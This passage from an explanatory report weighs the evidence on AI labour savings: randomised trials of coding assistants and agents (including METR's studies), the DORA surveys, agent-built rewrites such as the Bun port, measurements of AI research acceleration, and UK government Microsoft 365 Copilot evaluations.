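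Insurers' accounts contain a better measure, loss adjustment expense, which is the cost of investigating and settling claims, including the pay of claims staff but excluding the payouts. If automation reduces labour, this expense should fall for each claim of a given type, after adding the cost of the software. The company-wide total is too broad to test the Allianz project, because small claims for spoiled food make up very little of Allianz's business. A test would need the handling cost of those claims alone, before and after Allianz introduced the agents, and the company's 80% figure does not provide it.

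## Did coding assistants speed up programmers as much as forecast?

Unlike claims processing, programming has been studied in a series of randomised trials that compared work with and without AI. The trials up to mid-2025 tested coding assistants, which suggest code while a programmer stays in charge of each step. The earliest assistants suggested the next few lines, like autocomplete on a phone. By early 2025 they could also answer questions in a chat window and edit several files on request. Many programmers have since moved to coding agents, so these results are partly out of date. They are still useful for judging forecasts, because in one trial the researchers collected predictions before the work began.

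### A web server in 71 minutes

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub made its assistant Copilot generally available, researchers from GitHub, its owner Microsoft and MIT tested it in a trial with 95 freelance programmers (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). Each freelancer had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that would read a request and return the right reply. They started from a skeleton program and could see the twelve automatic tests their code had to pass. The researchers timed each freelancer from opening the assignment until the code first passed all twelve tests.

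Among those who finished, the group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the group without it, a time saving of 55.8%. The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", but it is a 126% increase in speed. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving, the range that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%.

The task suited the tool because it was small, new and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues point out that the model had probably learned from a lot of similar code. The freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. Nobody had to maintain the code afterwards, and the researchers did not assess its quality beyond the twelve tests.

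Unlike the programmers in later studies, these freelancers underestimated the benefit. Copilot users estimated their productivity gain at 35% on average. The other group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same estimate, so the users seem to have learned little from an hour with the tool about how much time it saved.

The 55.8% saving was soon used in larger claims. Peng and colleagues noted that 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and that a gain of this size across all of them would save a significant amount. A 55.8% saving on that pay would be worth about $259 billion a year, but this estimate assumes that the result of a short exercise applies to the whole job. Peng and colleagues also called for research on other kinds of task. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of AI for programmers,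 cites the same experiment and builds on it.

A later trial inside Google found a smaller effect. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that programmers with AI were about 21% faster, again on a task that the researchers had set.

### Nearly five thousand programmers at work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen staff, partly to decide how widely to adopt it. The other staff at Microsoft and Accenture had to wait several months. At the manufacturer, all teams got access within about two months, in random order.

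Among the 4,867 programmers studied at the three companies, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (submitted sets of changes) per week. At Microsoft, where the average had been 0.86 a week, that would be about one extra pull request every four and a half weeks.

The 26% gain applies to programmers who used Copilot, and many who had access did not use it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft group signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, programmers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without. The paper's figures imply that, on average, only about 18% of the group had adopted Copilot during those weeks. If access made no difference to the rest, the gain among adopters was about 22% (3.9/0.18). The combined 26% estimate uses the same reasoning but gives more weight to the weeks when the groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

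Scaling up a small difference also scales up the noise, and output was already very noisy. In 63% of weeks, a Microsoft programmer completed no pull requests. Cui and colleagues' standard error gives a range of roughly 6% to 46% for the combined gain. The separate estimates are 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's is clearly distinguishable from chance.

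Two other calculations give lower figures. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The rough result was a 39% fall in pull requests, and including it would reduce the combined gain to 21%. A simpler comparison of adopters with non-adopters, before and after adoption, gives a gain of 6%. The researchers trust this figure less because people choose whether and when to adopt a tool, which can bias the comparison.

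The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among Copilot users. At Accenture, the success rate of builds, which turn code into a runnable program, fell by 17%.

Newer and more junior programmers seem to have gained more. Microsoft programmers with less than the median time at the company (between two and four years) completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, while those who had been there longer completed 13% more. Junior staff completed 40% more and senior staff 7% more. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but two other measures of output show the same pattern.

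A forecast based on the web-server experiment would have put the rise in output at these companies at 126%, almost five times the actual figure. The two results are still compatible, because programmers also plan, attend meetings and review each other's work. If writing code took 37% of the week and Copilot cut that time by 55.8%, output would rise by 26%. Cui and colleagues give the time spent on other work as one likely reason for the smaller effect, along with Copilot being less suited to some coding tasks.

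### Forecasts made before the work

The best test of a forecast from this period is a trial by Becker and colleagues, in which programmers misjudged how long they took when using AI. The researchers work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

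Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed. Because the jobs were set before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look productive by dividing the work into smaller pieces later.

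When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their code for the project's normal review and reported how long they had spent on it, including time on any changes the reviewer requested. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received details of the design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI, and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

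| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a job that takes 100 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the jobs | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured change in time. The lower end is close to zero, so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these programmers down. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasts, since even a 2% increase in time is far from a 24% saving.

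The simple averages show a larger slowdown of 34%. However, the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder. Programmers had forecast that these jobs would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the job took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise. ε is everything else that affected the time. The model compares jobs of similar expected difficulty, and the percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. A β of 0.174 means that jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

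The programmers misjudged how much time AI would save overall, but they predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest and had some idea of where AI would help. On jobs where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to find out how the programmers spent their time. After they removed faulty recordings and those where programmers had broken the rules, 74 jobs remained to compare. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

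Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on jobs with AI, and waiting took about 4%. Together, these would take about 15 minutes of a 119-minute job. This time, plus the time spent prompting and the extra idle time, exceeded the time AI saved on coding and searching.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. One of the five was unreliable output: programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the programmers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One programmer reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it and doing the job by hand.

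Three other likely causes concern the projects. The programmers already knew the code well, so AI could help them less, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had often done before. The projects were also large and complex, and programmers said the AI sometimes made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code. Finally, much of what the programmers knew about a project was not written down. One explained that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, but the model had no access to that information.

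The fifth cause is over-optimism. Programmers could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was saving them time. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, and an employer might value that ease even though it does not reduce hours. One programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

Several other explanations fit the data poorly. The slowdown was about the same when the researchers measured time from the recordings instead of the programmers' reports. It also remained among programmers who used a similar editor in both conditions. The models were among the best available at the time. But the study had only 16 programmers, so the researchers warn against relying on any single comparison between subgroups.

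### Objections to the METR trial

The most common objection is that the programmers were still learning to use the tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He suspected that AI assistance has a steep learning curve and that the trial had tested people who were still near the start of it. The only participant with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor worked faster with AI.

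Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's programmers had. More than 90% of METR's programmers had used language models before, and the expert forecasters knew how little experience the programmers had with Cursor. Rush also noted that long use of AI might make people worse at programming without it, so AI would look more helpful even if their work with it had not improved. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not measure their effect.

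The data offer limited support for the learning-curve theory. Leaving out each programmer's first eight jobs with AI made little difference to the result. After publication, a second participant reported having already used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This programmer had been slower with AI, and including their jobs in the most experienced group reduces that group's gain from about 25% to roughly zero. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes the faster participant, Quentin Anthony, who thought the result depended less on programming ability than on avoiding certain traps, such as repeatedly asking the AI for a complete solution it was unlikely to find.

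Recht (2025), a computer scientist, objects to the study's statistical analysis. Programmers chose the order of their tasks, so they may have done some when tired and others after practice with the tool. The model also assumes that AI changes everybody's time by the same proportion. Recht therefore distrusts the confidence interval and would prefer to report only the averages and how widely the times varied.

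Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect from the order of the jobs, although no participant reported choosing an order that would favour one condition. They also calculated the interval in several other ways. Allowing for differences between programmers made it somewhat wider, which matters because the original interval nearly touches zero. But the simple averages that Recht prefers put the slowdown at 34%, which would make the forecasts look worse. Recht agrees that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

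Another possible weakness is that METR paid programmers $150 an hour, so they lost no money by working slowly. The researchers answer that a bonus for each finished job could have encouraged people to split jobs up or lower their standards. Programmers earned the hourly rate with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if AI made it easier to lose focus. This is possible, since people were idle more often when they had AI, but the extra idle time accounted for only part of the slowdown.

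The sample may also have left out enthusiasts who did not want to give up AI on half their tasks, a problem that became much worse in METR's follow-up with newer tools. And 16 programmers in mature projects cannot represent the whole profession. METR (2025) lists six conclusions that readers should not draw, including that AI fails to speed up most programmers and that future models will not help even in these projects.

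### Why the trials can all be right

Familiarity with the code probably explains a good part of the gap. The programmers in the web-server experiment had almost no existing code to learn, while METR's participants had years of knowledge of their code that the AI lacked. They found the AI more useful on unfamiliar work. One who had never worked with Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when code changes) estimated that AI had saved three hours. The Microsoft results fit this pattern, since long-serving and senior staff seem to have gained less than newcomers.

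The standard for finished work also differed. The web server was complete when it passed twelve visible tests, while code in METR's projects also had to satisfy a reviewer, follow the project's style and come with its own tests and documentation. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change for some of these projects but failed to meet such requirements. Some of that code might have counted as finished in the web-server experiment, but a programmer would still have to complete it for use in a mature project.

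A programmer can submit more pull requests with AI even when each job takes longer. Suppose a programmer finishes ten jobs a month and submits one pull request for each. With AI, each job takes 19% longer, so the programmer finishes only 8.4 jobs a month, 16% fewer. If AI also leads the programmer to submit an average of 1.5 pull requests per job, the monthly number of pull requests rises 26%, to 12.6.

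There is no evidence that this happened at the three companies. Cui and colleagues argue that an organisation's habits and rules tend to keep the size of its pull requests stable. Differences in people and projects more likely explain the gap between the trials.

The newest tools produced the least favourable result, so better technology does not explain the pattern. Copilot in 2022 mostly completed lines of code, whereas METR's programmers could ask Cursor to search a project and make changes across it. A model's improvement on standard tests was therefore a poor predictor of how much time it would save a particular group of people.

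### Delivery and stability

None of these trials shows whether a whole organisation delivers working software sooner. Google's DORA research programme examines this through a large annual survey of technology workers. The survey covers throughput (how quickly and how often changes reach users) and instability (how often those changes fail and need repair).

In DORA's 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and more instability. In the 2025 edition, based on nearly 5,000 responses, it was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability, according to the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025). People who used AI more also reported better code quality and more time on valuable work, but no less burnout. According to TechTarget, the share of respondents using AI rose from 76% to 90% between the two surveys, and more than 80% said it had made them more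 productive.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this order of events was no surprise, because organisations feel constant pressure to move faster and stability comes second. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Both explanations are plausible, but a survey that measures AI use and performance at the same time cannot establish that one caused the other, because better organisations may have adopted AI earlier.

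The answers are also self-reports, and respondents who are enthusiastic about AI may rate everything connected with it generously. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, contrasts the survey with software logs in which review times for pull requests rose steeply. Enthusiasm is less likely to explain the survey's finding on instability, which is unfavourable to AI.

More instability can cancel out the time saved on coding, because failed changes have to be repaired. Suppose a change takes 5 hours to write and a failed one takes another 20 to repair. If 5% of changes fail, the average is 6 hours per change. If an assistant cuts writing time to 4 hours but the failure rate rises to 10%, the average is still 6 hours, even though programmers write each change faster and the team can release it sooner. DORA's survey does not record the hours spent on writing and repair, so it cannot show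 how often this happens.

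## Have coding agents changed the record since late 2025?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, plans a job, edits the files, runs the program and its tests, and uses the error messages to try again. The programmer specifies the job at the start and checks the result at the end, with little input in between.

A programmer using an assistant works throughout the job, so the job's length is a fair measure of the labour. With an agent, the labour is only the time the programmer spends on instructions, checking and repairs. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand. With an agent, the programmer writes instructions for 20 minutes, the agent runs for three hours, and the programmer checks its work for 40 minutes. The job still takes four hours, but the programmer works for only one of them and can spend the other three on something else, such as supervising more agents.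 Larger savings are therefore possible, but timing each job from start to finish can miss them.

### METR's second trial

After finding that AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025, METR began another trial that August with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (stores of a project's code). Developers again described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

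The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows that AI saved time, but both exclude a slowdown as large as the 19% in the first trial.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

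A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 4% of that time. The developer withholds an eleventh task, which AI cuts from 20 hours to two. The trial records a 4% saving, but across all eleven tasks the hours fall from 40 to 21.2, a saving of 47%. This example is extreme, and METR believes only a minority of tasks and developers were missing.

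METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier for developers to refuse, though METR thinks their high expectations of AI mattered more. Some developers did not finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. The time records are also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. A developer who supervises two jobs in the same hour might record an hour for each, which would double the recorded labour.

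An analyst used METR's published data to test whether developers could predict where AI would help. AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict this, but the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after experimenting with the data and did not calculate margins of error. The estimated overall saving rose to about 20% when the analyst assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the sample. The missing tasks may have been more favourable than any that developers submitted, so even this seemingly generous assumption may be too cautious.

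A better trial would be hard to design. If METR chose the tasks itself, developers could not withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. If it randomly assigned developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI, even more of them would probably refuse to take part. METR considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the saving has grown since early 2025, although it thinks some growth is likely.

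### The Bun port

The largest reported savings come from single projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The port of 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, has an interest in the result. Anthropic makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

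Sumner wanted to use Rust because its compiler, which turns code into runnable software, rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. About three hours of discussion with Claude first produced a guide to matching patterns in the two languages. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for bugs without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

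Early in the full run, the agents interfered with one another's changes, and Sumner had to restrict the commands they could use. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation then took about two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours. The agents also had to get Bun's tests to pass. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. When they made mistakes, he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

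The 11 days come from the project's records, but the comparison is with Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. If that means three engineers working 220 days each, the port took 11 person-days instead of 660, a saving of 98%. If Sumner overestimated the manual work fivefold, the saving would still be 92%. If his estimate was right but three engineers then had to spend three months improving the translated code, the saving would be 73%. The overestimate and the extra work together would eliminate the saving.

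*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports that the ported code passed 99.8% of the existing tests but contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations that Rust's compiler cannot check for memory errors. Those checks were the reason for the port, so part of its benefit depends on later work, which Sumner had planned from the start. The port appears to work in ordinary use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change, according to Willison. He puts the AI cost before the merge at about $165,000 at public prices.

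Without agents, however, Bun's team would not have spent a year on a rewrite. Sumner says the team could not have gone that long without delivering anything to users, and it had planned to enforce stricter coding rules in Zig instead. The saving therefore resembles the hours that document-review software is credited with saving on files nobody would have read. Bun's users got a port they would not otherwise have had, but the team's total hours fall only if it now spends less time on memory bugs.

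### Why rewrites suit agents

A rewrite of a finished program is easy to specify and check, because the new version should do what the old one did. Bun's tests contain about a million assertions, or individual checks of its behaviour. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same ones on the Zig and Rust versions. An agent could fail and try again without anyone reading the failed attempts.

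GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work in about three and a half months. That is much longer than the Bun port took, but still short compared with the engineer's estimate for doing it without agents.

Agents can also build large programs from scratch. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers began with an empty repository and had about a million lines of code five months later, all written by Codex. They spent their time specifying what they wanted and building ways for the agent to test its own work. The team grew to seven, and OpenAI estimates that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, according to an outside summary also titled *Harness Engineering*.

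| Project | Recorded | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 11 days, one engineer supervising | A small team for a year by hand |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | About 3.5 months, mostly one engineer; about $120,000 for AI | A whole team for one or two years by hand |
| OpenAI's new product | Five months, three engineers at first | Ten times as long by hand |

OpenAI's engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day, about 20 times the rate that Cui and colleagues recorded at Microsoft before its programmers had Copilot. That ratio is a poor measure of the labour saved, because a team starting from an empty repository has no existing code that it might break and can choose how to divide its work. All three projects are also successes that companies or engineers chose to publicise, and projects that agents failed to finish are less likely to be written up.

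### More code and the pace of research

AI companies have the newest agents and write a lot of software, so large savings should appear there early. AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

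These findings are compatible because AI can write a large share of a team's code while saving a smaller share of its labour. If a research team spends 30% of its time writing code and AI does three-quarters of that work, the team saves at most 22.5% of its hours, before subtracting the time it spends checking the AI's code. That saving would not shorten a training run, which can take weeks of computing however quickly someone writes the code.

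Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic in November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab may have sped up since October, or AI may have contributed to its progress without raising the pace much above the earlier trend. The October assessment is a stronger basis for estimating acceleration than a remark in an interview, but the tools are changing so quickly that it may already be out of date.

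There is more evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

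Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast models improve, which depends on staff numbers and computing power as well as on the labour each improvement takes. The estimate makes a large saving in researchers' time more plausible but does not show how large the saving is.

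OpenAI's figures show that the gain can vary widely between tasks in the same company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day in computing, so an hour of saved labour may be expensive.

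### Tasks of up to 27 hours

METR also tests what agents can do alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes those people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the longest horizon among public models was 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

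A model with a horizon of 27 hours can save much less than 27 hours of labour. Suppose a programmer spends an hour specifying a 27-hour task and four hours checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 50% success rate, the programmer spends an average of 18.5 hours, a saving of 31%. If automatic tests replace the four hours of checking, the saving rises to 46%. If the tests also let the agent retry until it succeeds, the labour could fall towards the one hour of specification, provided the task is within the agent's ability.

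Models did worse on tasks that have no automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A company that extrapolated from the coding tasks to all of its research work would therefore expect too much of the models.

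The horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, and those times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the times to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Rapid improvement is therefore more certain than the exact number of hours.

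### Which older estimates are now too low?

The 19% slowdown from early 2025 is too pessimistic for experienced open-source developers who use current agents. The savings of 4% and 18% in METR's second trial are probably also too low for them, because the trial missed tasks favourable to AI and its tools are now about a year old. Even forecasters who followed the field closely underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

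Programmers in METR's first trial forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. That figure is well within the second trial's confidence interval for the ten programmers who took part in both, so the forecast may have become accurate about a year later.

Estimates for rewriting well-tested programs need the largest revision. Managers who rejected such a project because it would take a team a year should estimate it again, including the work of improving the code afterwards.

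The older trials are still the best evidence on a programmer's whole week, because there seems to be no published randomised trial that measures hours with the agents released during 2026. The 26% rise in pull requests with Copilot probably understates the gain on work that agents can finish and tests can check, but the time spent on other work still limits the total gain. If writing code takes 37% of the week and an agent removes 90% of that time, the programmer saves a third of the week and can produce 50% more, before accounting for any extra checking.

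## Did the time civil servants reported saving show up in their departments' work?

Civil servants' briefings, emails and meeting notes are harder to count than programmers' finished code changes, and even harder to compare. When governments tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, their evaluators therefore relied mainly on what staff told them. This Copilot is built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and is a different product from GitHub's coding assistant. Several teams evaluated it, so their results also indicate how much an estimated saving depends on the method.

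### Twenty-six minutes a day

From October to December 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a trial with 20,000 licences across 12 public bodies. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users to estimate their daily saving by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts replaced each range with its midpoint, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour. In the House of Commons letter of March 2026, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee called the 26-minute figure "curiously specific" and asked how the government had calculated it. The precision comes from the averaging, since users chose only broad ranges.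 The average may be too low because of the one-hour cap, or too high if users overestimated their savings.

GDS scaled the saving up to 13 days a year. For example, 26 minutes a day over 225 working days comes to 97.5 hours, or 13 days of seven and a half hours. The government called this "nearly two weeks", which made the saving sound smaller than the survey implied. It had probably compared 13 working days with a 14-day calendar fortnight by mistake.

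About 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they were more active users than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If that fifth saved nothing and the others saved as much as the respondents who used the tool, the average saving across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. GDS did not survey staff without Copilot, so the trial had no comparison group.

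The government told Parliament in June 2025 that the data indicated "a strong impact on time savings" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). GDS, however, acknowledged that it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved, and advised readers to consider the figure alongside research on the true value of such estimates.

### Unused output and extra work

The Department for Business and Trade held 1,000 of the licences and ran its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. In November 2024 it asked licence holders to keep week-long diaries of their Copilot use, and 32% did, with rates of roughly 35% among volunteers and 18% among the randomly chosen staff. The evaluators did not reweight the results, partly because the two groups were about equally satisfied with Copilot, but equally satisfied people may still save different amounts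 of time.

When staff had discarded the output, or had done a task only because they had a Copilot licence, the evaluators replaced the reported saving with a loss equal to the time spent. Suppose three people each spend 30 minutes summarising a paper with Copilot and think it would have taken two hours by hand, a saving of 90 minutes each. The first needed the summary and used it, so that saving is unchanged. The second discarded the summary, and the third used it but would not have written one without Copilot, so each is counted as losing 30 minutes. The adjustment reduces the average saving from 90 minutes to 10.

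The Department for Business and Trade obtained these averages, in hours saved per use:

| Task | Uses recorded | As reported | Unused output counted as a loss | Extra tasks also counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Searching for information | 57 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
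| Brainstorming | 82 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Reviewing code | 17 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The saving on drafting barely changed, because staff used most of the drafts and would have had to write the documents anyway. Most of the apparent saving on brainstorming, editing and code review disappeared at the last step, because staff would not have done much of this work without the tool. Most of the apparent saving on presentations had already disappeared at the step before, because staff did not use many of the slides. Scheduling took longer with Copilot, but 14 uses are too few to estimate how much longer.

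For the people who kept diaries, multiplying each average by the number of uses gives a rough saving of 56 minutes per person per working day as reported, and 24 minutes after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but this may be a coincidence, since GDS made no such adjustment.

The average licence holder probably saved less time than the diary writers, who recorded about one use per working day. Microsoft logged 1.14 actions a day per licence holder, and one use can take several actions. If each use took two actions, the average licence holder saved about 15 minutes a day.

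The adjustment is right for measuring labour but understates value, since the third person in the example may have learned something useful from the summary. It also still relies on the worker's guess of how long the task would have taken without Copilot.

In the department's observed sessions, Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for people without it, and scored higher for accuracy. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18 and a half, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while people without Copilot scored 5. This might explain why the diaries show no saving on presentations, because inaccurate slides save no time if the worker has to discard or redo them. Each group had at most three people, so differences in skill could also account for these results.

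### No evidence of higher productivity

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. They interviewed six colleagues without licences, and none had noticed an improvement among licence holders.

This lack of evidence does not establish that Copilot had no effect. The department had collected no data on licence holders before the trial, did not compare their output with a control group's, and said productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation. A saving of 24 minutes is also only about 5% of a working day, and a colleague could easily miss a 5% increase in someone's output.

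Some of the saved time may not have gone into output. Several people told interviewers that they had spent it on policy or strategic work, while others had attended training or taken a lunchtime walk. A walk may benefit the worker, but it would not appear in any measure of the department's work.

### Work and Pensions adds a comparison group

From October 2024 to March 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 3,549 office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. The trial did not include jobcentre staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences from similar grades and business areas. This design is better than those of the other two UK evaluations, but the results still rely on self-reports, and the department had no data from before the trial.

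The headline result is a saving of 19 minutes a day, which Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports as the time each person saved. But the department calculated it by averaging its estimates for eight routine tasks, which range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The estimates add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day, yet only 30% of users thought they had saved even one hour. Some of the tasks may overlap, or the estimates may be too high. Either way, the 19 minutes are not a daily total and cannot be compared directly with the 26 minutes reported in the cross-government survey.

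Among users, 30% estimated that they saved more than an hour a day, 33% estimated 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% estimated less than 30 minutes. These answers average about 37 minutes a day under GDS's method, which takes the midpoint of each range and counts anything above an hour as one hour.

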